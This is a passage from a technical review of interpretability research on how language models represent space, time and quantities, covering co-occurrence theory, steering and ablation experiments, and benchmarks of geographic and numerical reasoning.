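None of these waves is a latitude or a year, since a wave bends and a coordinate should increase steadily. A linear probe can still recover the coordinate, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, the sum is

x = (2/π) · ( sin(πx) − sin(2πx)/2 + sin(3πx)/3 − … )

The slowest wave alone gives an R² of 0.61, two waves give 0.76, five give 0.89 and ten give 0.94. The probe can combine these waves into a direction along which latitude increases evenly, so the hidden states or word vectors don't have to contain one already.

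Karkada and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probe's error. When the probe uses the first r principal components, the unexplained share of the variance, 1 − R², falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D) for large r, where D is one for time and two for a map. Halving the limit therefore takes twice as many components for time and four times as many for a map, because the map probe must use all the slow waves in both directions. The proof requires the slow waves to come first among the components and the items to form a regular grid that wraps around.

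In a test on years, which don't wrap around, the error on the years used for fitting fell at about the predicted rate. The researchers took word vectors for the years from 1900 to 2020, fitted probes to 60 of them at a time and repeated this 100 times. With about 60 components, the probe could reproduce those 60 years almost exactly, but its error on the other years rose to a sharp peak. A ridge penalty removed this peak.

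A timeline made of waves would also explain why, in Llama-2, a probe needs fewer principal components to recover the rough order of names than their spacing. The slowest wave gives the approximate order, and the faster waves correct the spacing. Gurnee and Tegmark took this pattern as evidence for an explicit representation of place and time, but word vectors learned only from co-occurrence can show it too.

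The sum of waves need not stay straight beyond the places a probe was trained on, which may help explain why probes fail on continents left out of their training.

### Tests on Wikipedia and on a language model

To test the predicted shapes, Karkada and colleagues made vectors for the 25,000 most frequent words in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They counted two words as co-occurring if they were at most 16 words apart, and gave more weight to closer pairs.

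The months form the predicted circle, except "May", which is also a verb. The researchers left it out when they calculated the principal components. When they treated each calendar date, such as "January 1", as one word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

The years from 1700 to 2020 form the predicted open loop, with kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that their years co-occur with other years in unusual ways, which breaks the symmetry. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves well but usually gets their absolute size wrong. The simple version of the theory assumes M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative as positive ones.

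For places, the researchers used the 48 contiguous US states. The states are unevenly spaced, so the researchers couldn't find the eigenvectors with a formula. They computed them numerically from an artificial table in which the similarity between two states depends only on the distance between their centres. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and similar patterns appear in the Wikipedia vectors, in the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The researchers compared the patterns mainly by eye. For Gemma 2 2B, they also had to skip the first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

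Months and years also form the expected shapes in Gemma's hidden states, with one exception. Because Gemma reads numerals digit by digit, years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar hidden states. A rule based only on distance in time would place these years far apart.

According to Karkada and colleagues, Prieto and colleagues (2026) observed cyclic correlations between months in Wikipedia and found that nonlinear autoencoders learn a circle by approximately performing principal component analysis. This is close to the mechanism in the theory, since principal components are also eigenvectors of a table of similarities. Karkada and colleagues also cite Modell and colleagues (2025) among those who found circles in language models for cyclic concepts, including months, weekdays and the hues of the colour wheel. The circle of hues suggests that the explanation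 could extend beyond time and space, provided that similar colours also appear in similar contexts.

### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

The circle of months doesn't come only from how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in M to zero, as if months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts, and then calculated new vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors closely matched the deleted values.

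The rest of the vocabulary still carries the information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" appears more often with "August". "December" and "January" both tend to appear near words like "ski", so their vectors end up close even if the two months never appear together. Latent semantic analysis relies on the same effect when it places Memphis near Nashville.

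To confirm this explanation, the researchers reduced the table to the twelve months and a few other words, still without any co-occurrence data between months. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. With the 100 most seasonal words, the reconstruction became very accurate.

A simple model shows how one hidden variable, the time of year, can produce both the symmetry and the robustness. Suppose that each word i has a peak time tᵢ and becomes more or less frequent over the year:

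P(i at time t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The function g has the same shape for every word and is highest at the word's own peak. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · (1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where K measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. Co-occurrence relative to chance then depends only on the time between the two peaks, which is the symmetry that the theory needed as an assumption before. In this model, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. Deleting 144 entries from a table of 625 million hardly affects them if enough other words are seasonal.

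The circle reappears because the vectors have only 1,000 dimensions, so they have to encode mainly the patterns that many words share. Vectors with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the deleted entries as zeros.

The experiment changed the table of counts, not the text itself, so sentences that mention two months still contributed to each month's links with other words. According to Karkada and colleagues, an earlier study by Chiang and colleagues (2020) removed from the text every sentence that contained both words of a pair, and analogies such as king − queen + woman = man still worked in the word vectors.

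This robustness makes the co-occurrence explanation harder to rule out. Showing that a language model's training text never mentions two towns together would not rule it out, because the text could still link both towns to the same rivers, dialects, crops and football leagues. It also means the co-occurrence counts aren't arbitrary. "Ski" is associated with winter because of snow, and Louwerse and Zwaan likewise argue that language reflects relations in the physical world because speakers draw on their knowledge of it.

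### Where the theory is incomplete

The theory assumes that similarity depends only on distance, which is a stronger assumption for places than for months. It implies that two towns 50 km apart would be equally similar whether or not a border and a change of language lay between them. The US states can't be used to test this, since they share a national government and a main language. Country membership accounts for much of the probes' success on the world list, so a theory of the world map would probably have to combine smooth waves with sharp differences between countries.

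Karkada and colleagues extended the seasonal model to include yes-or-no attributes such as gender or royalty. In the extended model, the seasonal waves and the attributes occupy separate dimensions, so the circle remains. But the model assumes that season and attribute affect co-occurrence independently. Country and location don't fit this assumption, because knowing the country narrows down the coordinates.

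The mathematical results also apply only to word vectors. For language models, the evidence is that their shapes resemble those found in word vectors. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models learn simple correlations between pairs of tokens before more complex patterns, which makes a common origin plausible. A direct test would be to train language models on texts with different co-occurrence patterns and check whether their circles and maps change accordingly. The deletion experiment did this only for word vectors.

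Language models can also improve on the shapes they might inherit from co-occurrence counts. When Gemma reads only the name of a month, "May" is out of place on the circle in every layer. When the name follows "The month of the year is", the distortion fades over successive layers and the circle becomes more regular. A static word vector can't adjust to context. The theory describes the circle found in both static vectors and language models, but it doesn't yet explain how context moves "May" into place.

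## Does the model use the coordinates, dates and quantities a probe finds?

Word co-occurrence may explain how latitude gets into a model's hidden states, but only an intervention can show whether the later layers use it.

### What counts as evidence of use?

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of a direction d to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + α · d

The number α sets the strength. If the model uses the variable that d represents, a larger α should move its answers further, and a negative α should move them the other way. A single changed answer is weak evidence that the model uses the variable, because any large enough disturbance will change some answer.

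Moving hidden states the same distance in a random direction shows how much of an effect comes from the disturbance alone. This is a fair control because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost always nearly at right angles to the one of interest, as *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) explains. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how models represent whether an answer is correct, moving Qwen2-7B's hidden states along the learned direction had an effect of 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. Studies that switch off attention heads need an equivalent control. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) matches each removed head with a random head from the same layer that makes a contribution of similar size.

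The intervention should also not affect the model's predictions on unrelated text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore compares directions at strengths that change predictions on neutral sentences by the same small amount.

An intervention can fail even if the model uses the variable, because a probe's weights may be the wrong direction in which to push the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, where the first is latitude plus some noise and the second is the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But a change in latitude affects only the first number, so the right direction to push is (1, 0). Pushing along (1, −1) also changes the second number.

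An intervention that changes a model's behaviour as intended may not recreate a state the model normally uses, because different interventions can produce the same behaviour. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines this problem.

### Space and time neurons

To find out whether single neurons use the coordinates and dates a probe finds, Gurnee and Tegmark searched Llama-2 for MLP neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. A neuron's input weights determine what it reads from the hidden state, and its output weights determine what it adds. When they multiplied the hidden states of names by these weights, the results tracked the true places or dates. For neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B (L19.3610), the correlation with the release dates of songs, films and books is 0.77.

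"Language Models Represent Space and Time" calls neurons whose weights match a probe "very strong evidence" that the model has learned spatial and temporal features and uses them, because the neurons, unlike the probe, were trained only on next-token prediction. However, the paper used the probe, which was trained on labels, to select these neurons from the model's roughly 350,000 MLP neurons. A correlation of 0.77 over thousands of titles can't be luck, but the neuron might respond to something that goes with the date, such as a style of music. And if only a neuron's output weights match the probe, the neuron writes to the probe's direction, but later layers may not read from it.

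The experiments in the appendix of "Language Models Represent Space and Time" are better evidence that the model uses what a probe finds. In one, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2-7B the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They held one neuron, L19.3610, at a fixed value on every token, and recorded the probabilities of the top five next tokens for a range of such values. Changing the neuron's value could change the predicted decade for all three works.

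For comparison, Gurnee and Tegmark did the same with nine other neurons. They call these neurons random, but the nine are the first in the layer. They also didn't match the nine to L19.3610 for how strongly they affect the hidden state, so these neurons are a weak control for the size of the disturbance. Three works are also too few to show how reliably L19.3610 moves a date.

In the other experiment, they ran the model on Wikipedia articles with one neuron at a time set to zero, then listed the ten passages where next-token loss rose most.

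| Neuron | Largest rise in loss | The ten most affected passages |
|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 (space) | 2.11 | All describe climate, and seven stop just before a code for a tropical climate |
| L20.7423 (space) | 1.97 | Seven stop just before "Europe", "Western" or "Southern" |
| L18.9387 (time) | 2.25 | Nine stop at the title of an album or single, mostly from the early 1990s |
| L19.3610 (time) | 1.08 | Seven stop at or within a title, and two stop in the middle of a year |

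A rise of 2.11 means the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its previous value. The affected passages are consistent with neurons that carry information about place and period, but they don't show that the neurons encode coordinates. The first neuron could represent "tropical" and the second "European", and both properties would correlate with latitude or longitude across a list of places. Gurnee and Tegmark also don't report the average rise in loss or any results for random neurons, so we can't tell how unusual these effects are.

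The pinning experiment supports the claim that Llama-2-7B uses some information about dates. "Very strong evidence" overstates the case for space, because no space neuron was pinned and the ablation results are equally compatible with the model using labels for regions and climates rather than coordinates.

### Moving a city

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested coordinates directly in two smaller models, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters and DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion. They fitted probes to cities in 100 countries, then used the probes to edit the hidden states in small steps:

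new h = h − ∂L/∂h

L is the probe's error for the city, and ∂L/∂h is the direction in which that error grows fastest. Each step therefore moves the predicted position closer to the true one, and reversing the step's sign moves it farther away.

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name the country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Its accuracy rose when they moved earlier hidden states towards the true location, fell when they moved them away, and stayed the same when they added random noise. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not enough to change the predicted country. The edited location clearly reaches the last layer, but the classifier isn't part of the model, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-Neo uses the location in its own predictions.

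They then tested which word the model predicts after a city's name and "is located in the country of". The table shows the effect of 80 steps on the layer 12 hidden state at the end of the name.

| Measure | Towards the true location | Away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country ranked first | +0.2 percentage points | −50 percentage points |
| Correct country in the top five | +0.4 percentage points | −70 percentage points |
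| Average score (logit) of the correct country | +0.01 | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the gains are tiny because the model was already close to its best. But they report that accuracy fell almost to zero, so it must have started near 50%, with plenty of room to improve. If the model worked out the country from coordinates, better coordinates should have helped more.

The large losses are also hard to interpret. Steps away from the true location have no natural end point, so 80 of them can push a hidden state far outside its normal range and damage the other information it contains. A comparison with random noise would have tested for this, but Chen and colleagues report one only for the classifier.

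Both experiments also measure only the country. If the probe relied only on country labels, an edit towards Buenos Aires would strengthen the Argentina label, and the results would look much the same.

### Changing a birth year or a population

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) provides the best evidence for graded use of stored facts. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama-2-13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" for 1,000 well-known people or places per property. They then used partial least squares to find the directions along which the hidden states vary most closely with the model's answers. Because the labels were the model's own answers, the directions track what it would say even where it is wrong.

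For each property, they then edited the hidden states of 100 new people or places at 80 strengths, staying within the normal range along each direction. Each edit affected five layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name. The table shows some of the model's answers for Popper, who was born in 1902, after edits along two of the directions.

| Strength of the edit | First direction | Fifth direction |
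|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

The first direction is the most predictive, but the fifth gives a more orderly sequence of years. So the direction that best predicts a variable is not always the best one for changing it.

Heinzerling and Inui measured the effect of editing as the rank correlation between edit strength and the model's answer. The correlation averaged 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The elevation result is surprising because elevation was the hardest property to predict, with an R² of only 0.43.

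Some of the changes are implausibly large. The model put the population of Zittau, a German town, at 40,000. The first small step upwards along the population direction changed this to 10 million, and stronger edits gave 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the answers jump to numbers common in text. The edits move the answer in the right direction, but not by a fixed number of people.

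Edits along one property's direction also change other properties. Edits along the birth-year direction changed the stated year of death with a rank correlation of 0.68, which could be correct behaviour, since someone born later usually dies later. But side effects were large across all pairs of properties, averaging 0.58 in Llama-2-13B and 0.53 in the 7-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.85 and 0.65 for the intended property. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may have a shared direction for small and large numbers in general, which later layers turn into a year, a height or a population depending on the question.

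A comparison with unrelated properties is demanding in one respect, because it can reveal a general small–large direction that random directions would miss. But it doesn't replace a comparison with random directions, and Heinzerling and Inui don't report one for the edits.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) tests a more precise kind of control. It fits a curve to the release dates of songs, films and books, then adds the curve's vector for a target year to the hidden state. An edit succeeds to the extent that the model gives a year within two years of the target. The edits had some success, but both their success and the best layer to edit depended heavily on the target year. Except for targets in the 1950s, the edits hardly affected the probability that the model answered with a year at all, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the changes in its answers.

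### Facts that depend on the year

Birth years and release dates are fixed, but the answer to "who was president of South Korea?" depends on the year being asked about. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that connect the year to the fact. For each fact and year, they identified the set of connections in the model that mattered for the right answer. A few "temporal heads" appeared in almost every set for time-dependent facts but in none for constant facts, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit.

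The table shows the average probability of the correct answer before and after the researchers switched off these heads, two in Llama-2 and one in each of the other models.

| Model | Time-dependent facts | Constant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The effect is selective but modest. After the change, Llama-2 often named someone who was president in a different year, which suggests that it had lost the connection to the year rather than the whole fact. However, most of the probability remains, so other parts of the model must also contribute. Constant facts are also a weak comparison, because those questions contain no year for a head to pass on. Testing random heads of similar influence on the time-dependent questions would show whether these few heads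 are special.

The heads also respond to indirect descriptions such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they do more than copy digits. But a model could treat 2004 as a label for a set of facts without placing it between 2003 and 2005, and switching off heads can't show whether the model uses the year as a label or as a position on a timeline.

Removing features can also damage a model's answers more broadly. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026), removing features common to many periods eliminated explicit references to time but also made the answers much worse.

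Other researchers try to shift the period a model answers from. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) runs a phrase such as "the year is 2010" through the model and adds the resulting vector while the model answers a question about the current president. *TARDIS* (2025) uses the difference between the average activations for texts from two periods. That difference reflects changes in topics and vocabulary as well as dates, so even a large improvement wouldn't show that the model uses a timeline.

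### Positions described in the prompt

A model can also work out a position from its prompt rather than recall it from training. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly. After the researchers reduced the hidden states to a few principal components, opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the vector for "above and right" lay close to the sum of "above" and "right". The average angle between such sums and the actual vectors was 6° after the reduction but 67° in the full hidden states, so this geometry describes only a small part of what the model represents.

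To test whether the model uses the vector for a relation, Tehenan and colleagues added it at the last token, just before the model named an object's direction. They did this 100 times for each relation.

| Relation | Successful changes |
|---|---|
| Above, below, left | 100% each |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

The overall rate is 74.3%. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst.

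A more basic weakness is that the correct response is the name of the relation, and the edit comes immediately before the model produces it. The vector for "above" may make the word "above" more likely without changing where the model represents any object. A better test would change the cup's represented position and then ask a question whose answer depends on it, such as whether the cup is higher than a third object. The study also covers only six relations and no distances, so it can't show a graded change.

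### Counting characters to the end of a line

The most complete account of how a model uses a quantity is about predicting line breaks. Many texts have lines of a fixed width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict where each line will break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

In the main example, lines hold at most 50 characters. The last line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters including the space, so the model starts a new line. If the word were "tin", it would fit. The model has to count the characters in the current line, work out the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

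A linear probe predicts the character count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, but the average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve rather than a single direction. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among these averages.

The curve makes the comparison with the line width possible. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results. If the count and the width each lay along a single line, the result would grow with both numbers instead of peaking when they were close. Because both lie on curves, a head can rotate one against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Its attention to the previous line break then peaks when the line is nearly full. In the hidden states, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the head's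 transformation, the similarity is close to 1, while a random head in the same layer produces almost no such structure.

A single attention head can't measure the remaining space precisely enough, since its output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Several heads respond most strongly at different distances, and together they distinguish all the values that matter. Later in the model, the representations of the remaining space and the next word's length are almost at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

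Gurnee and colleagues tested this account in two ways. They removed the dimensions that encode the count from an early layer and, as a control, removed the same number of random dimensions. Removing the count dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break, so the damage was specific. They also replaced the count in the aluminium example with other values c:

h′ = h − μ(42) + μ(c)

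Here μ(c) is the average hidden state for tokens with count c. "Aluminum" should fit on the line if the count is low enough, and the edit did change whether the model predicted a line break. Editing only the six dimensions was enough. A similar edit to the number of characters remaining also worked.

These tests include a random control, a check for wider damage and a change in the expected direction. Most studies of places and dates lack at least one of these. However, the replacement experiment used a single prompt, and outside researchers can't repeat it because Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a less clear-cut result from a related experiment, in which removing an idealised helix for the character count had little effect at first and raised the line-breaking error only as the lines got wider. Evidently, a fitted shape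 can leave out some of what a model uses.

The path of an edit also matters for other quantities that a model calculates from a prompt. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports edits to hidden states that encode the average of a distribution of numbers. Moving these states in a straight line distorted the predicted distribution, while moving them along the curve that normal hidden states form kept its shape closer to the target. Researchers who edit only along a probe's single direction may therefore underestimate how much a model uses a curved representation.

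### Which variables have causal evidence?

The evidence is strongest for quantities that the model reads or calculates from the prompt, including the digits, weekdays and months in earlier experiments.

| Variable | Where its value comes from | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Character count | Calculated from the prompt | Specific effects, with a random control |
| Digits, weekdays and months | Read from the prompt | Edits change the answer, though exact hits on digits are rare |
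| Relative position of objects | Described in the prompt | Steering works for most relations but may only promote the answer word |
| Year in a question about a changing fact | Read from the prompt, with the fact itself stored | Switching off a few heads has a modest, selective effect |
| Birth year | Stored | Graded changes in the right direction, with large side effects |
| Release date | Stored | One neuron can change the decade, and steering towards a year partly works |
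| Population and elevation | Stored | Changes in the right direction, with implausible jumps for population |
| Latitude and longitude | Stored | Edits affect the country, and longitude responds only weakly |

None of these experiments tests whether a model uses a stored position within a country. A researcher could test this by fitting a latitude direction on places outside Spain, shifting the model's representation of Seville north along it, and then asking the model whether Seville or Madrid is further north and what language people speak in Seville. If the model uses latitude as a coordinate, the first answer should change once the shift roughly matches the real difference in latitude between the two cities, and the second should stay the same. If the model relies on the label "Spain" instead, the shift would either leave both answers unchanged or also change which country the model places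 Seville in.

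## Do models with decodable coordinates and dates reason well about space and time?

Even if a probe places Madrid north of Seville, the model may be unable to answer correctly when asked which city is further north. The most direct check is to probe a model and question it about the same items. Few studies do this for real places or dates, and the most detailed comparison of probe results with a model's answers concerns the size of numbers.

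### Probes and answers in the same model

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They also fitted a linear probe to the hidden state at the end of the question to predict which number is larger. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, but they did badly when the notations differed. The table shows five of the models.

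| Model | Correct answers | Probe accuracy | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55% | 95% | 96% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 99% | 96% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, whatever the values were. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from many labelled pairs, while the models saw one worked example before answering. Further training on such questions (fine-tuning) removed most of the difference. GPT-4.1, a larger model from 2025, also did much better, answering 94% correctly.

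Similar gaps appear for positions that a model works out from its input. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested whether Emu3, a model trained on text and images, could tell if a list of movements leads back to the starting point. A probe read the end position from Emu3 with a score of 0.904, but the model answered only 12% to 18% of the questions correctly. Since guessing yes or no should get about half of them right, Emu3 may often have failed to give a usable answer. If so, the low accuracy is weak evidence about how it handles positions.

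*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) gives a clearer result from a test with images. A probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B read vertical position with 94% accuracy, but the model itself chose correctly between two vertical positions only 58.5% of the time. For depth, the model was right 30.7% of the time, significantly worse than guessing. Its answers therefore depended on something related to depth, but it tended to get the direction backwards.

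For text, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that spatial variables are most decodable in the middle layers, with an R² of up to 0.40, and much less decodable in the final layers. It concludes that the spatial information is fragile and only weakly connected to the models' decisions. The final layers prepare the next token, and the model may already have used the position by then, so the drop in decodability is not in itself a failure. Changing the middle layers did shift the answers.

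The closest test of real dates and coordinates found a smaller gap between encoding a quantity and using it. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) had Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B compare people's birth and death years and the latitudes of places. It concludes that the models make these comparisons using the linear subspaces that encode the quantities. So a decodable quantity can help a model reason, although GPT-2's weekday circles show that it doesn't always.

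### Directions, distances and routes

Behavioural tests cover newer models but usually can't include a probe, because companies keep the hidden states of their best models private. In *GPSBench*, Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) tested 14 models, all from 2025, on 17 tasks. They turned off extended reasoning or set it low where they could, so the scores may understate what the models can do. The table shows the scores of three OpenAI models. For distances and bearings, the score is 100% minus the average percentage error.

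| Task | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from one named city to another | 64.8% | 56.6% | 58.5% |
| Nearest of four named cities | 84.4% | 89.6% | 73.3% |
| Name of the city at given coordinates | 16.8% | 12.9% | 2.5% |
| Distance between given coordinates | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Bearing between given coordinates | 97.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Direction between given coordinates | 47.5% | 46.6% | 70.7% |

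These models calculate distances and bearings almost perfectly when given the coordinates, but they score much lower when they have to supply the locations themselves. The 14 models averaged 51.8% on directions between named cities, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

The last row of the table casts some doubt on the direction scores. GPT-5-mini calculates bearings with an average error of 0.2% but picks the expected direction less than half the time. In one sample question, the expected direction from a point in Kenya to one in Portugal is west, although the shortest route starts at a bearing of 321°, closer to north than to west. The expected answers may follow a flat map or an inconsistent rule. But Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 87.2% for named cities, so the expected answers for cities can't be arbitrary.

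Finding the city at given coordinates is harder still. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, named the right city 23% of the time and the right country 97%. The scoring is strict, and "Porto" would count as wrong for one point across the river from it, where the expected answer is the suburb of Canidelo. Moving the coordinates by up to about a kilometre made little difference, which Truong and colleagues take as a sign of understanding rather than memorised coordinates. But a model that can only identify the country or province would be equally unaffected.

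Country labels also seem to distort judgements about direction. Truong and colleagues found that models put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States. Portland is further north, at 45.5° compared with Toronto's 43.7°. When the researchers added coordinates to 22 questions of this kind, the number of correct answers rose by five, or 22.7 percentage points. The test is too small to show how common this mistake is.

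Questions about routes look easier, with the models averaging 86.4% when asked whether one city lies roughly on the direct path between two others. However, Truong and colleagues chose the three cities from around the world, so the right answer is probably "no" most of the time, and a model could score well by always answering "no".

### Maps of land and water

An informal experiment from 2025 made models' geographic answers visible as maps. The experimenter sampled points across the globe, usually every two degrees, which makes about 16,200 points. For each point, he gave the model the coordinates and told it to answer only "Land" or "Water". Each question was separate, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. If a and b are the logarithms of the probabilities of the two words, the brightness of each point on the map is

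P(land) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

For models that don't reveal their probabilities, he usually asked four times and used the share of "Land" answers.

The maps generally improve with size within a model family. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, classified the whole Earth as land. At 7 billion parameters, separate blobs appeared for the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania, and larger versions added recognisable outlines of Africa and South America. Similarly, GPT-4.1 produced one of the sharpest maps, while its smallest version, GPT-4.1-nano, did poorly. But map quality didn't depend only on size. The version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code had a much worse map than the ordinary version, and Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

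In the weaker maps, the land forms smooth blobs rather than spots around large cities. The experimenter argued that this is evidence against simple memorisation, since city coordinates appear most often in text. Smooth blobs could also arise because similar numbers have similar hidden states. One of the Qwen2.5 maps has a cross where latitude and longitude are the same number, so the form of the coordinates affects some answers.

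These maps and a probe's maps test different abilities. Probing starts with a place's name and recovers its coordinates, whereas the land-or-water question starts with coordinates and requires a fact about the place. A person who can draw the continents from memory might still struggle to say what lies at 14° south, 52° west. The experimenter also compared the maps only by eye, so small differences between models mean little.

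### Small models trained on a known world

Researchers can't control what a model learns about geography from ordinary text, so Park (2026) trained small transformers only on questions about 5,075 real cities in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. Each city appears as a code, and the model never sees its coordinates. For example, the training line "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" gives the distance between two cities. The six other tasks include angles, compass directions, areas and whether two line segments cross.

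For most of the tasks, linear probes could recover the coordinates from a model trained on that task alone, but the hidden states were arranged differently for each task. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, while training on angles produced a surface. When Park trained one model on all seven tasks, its leading principal components showed a recognisable world map without any probe. No model could learn the crossing task alone, but models could learn it when trained on any other task as well.

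The arrangement of the cities settled within about the first 15% of training, but accuracy continued to improve, apparently because the model spent the rest of training learning to use that arrangement.

Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis and trained the seven-task model further on questions about them. After training on distances alone, the model could answer distance questions about Atlantis but no other kind. Training on angles improved its answers on every task. In experiments with two tasks at a time, a probe fitted to the real cities had nearly ten times as much error in placing Atlantis when one of the tasks was distance than when neither was. When Park included Atlantis from the start, the probe placed it as well as other cities, so its location in the ocean didn't cause the errors.

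A model can therefore learn correct distances for a new city without adding the city to its decodable map. These models are small and were trained only on geometry, so we don't know whether large language models learn new places the same way.

Finding a route also takes more than a map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examines TaxiGPT, a model trained on routes through Manhattan whose best version makes legal turns 99% of the time. Vafa and colleagues trained it in 2024 and concluded that it was far from recovering the real street map. The new study finds that the model does have a map and uses it, along with a separate "goal compass" that favours legal turns towards the destination. In the training run the study followed, the model could represent legal moves and the direction of the goal before it could locate itself precisely.

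### Why answers can be worse than the probe's

The gap may exist because the quantity is present at the name but never reaches the place where the model produces its answer. This doesn't seem to be a problem for direct questions. When AlQuabeh and colleagues asked models for birth years and populations, they could read information about both at the question mark after the name, though less reliably for populations. Yuchi and colleagues could even decode the result of the comparison at the end of the question.

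The information may still appear in layers too late for the model to use it. Yuchi and colleagues found that the best probes for numbers in scientific notation were near the last layers, where little processing remains. Across their models, probe accuracy on the first three layers also predicted answer accuracy. This supports the idea, but it is a correlation across only seven models.

Models can make mistakes when comparing two items even if they can state both values. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models for quantities such as river lengths, mountain heights and city populations, then asked which of two items had the larger value. All the models would have made fewer mistakes if they had compared their own numbers. To find out what the models relied on instead, the researchers built a balanced set of questions that independently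 varied the order of the items, their popularity and their word associations.

The order of the items had the largest effect in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured. The models also tended to choose the more popular item, and word associations had a smaller effect. Models with 32 billion parameters relied more on their own numbers when these were accurate, while those with 7 or 8 billion did not. None of the ten quantities was a date or a coordinate, but the same shortcuts could easily affect questions about which of two people lived earlier.

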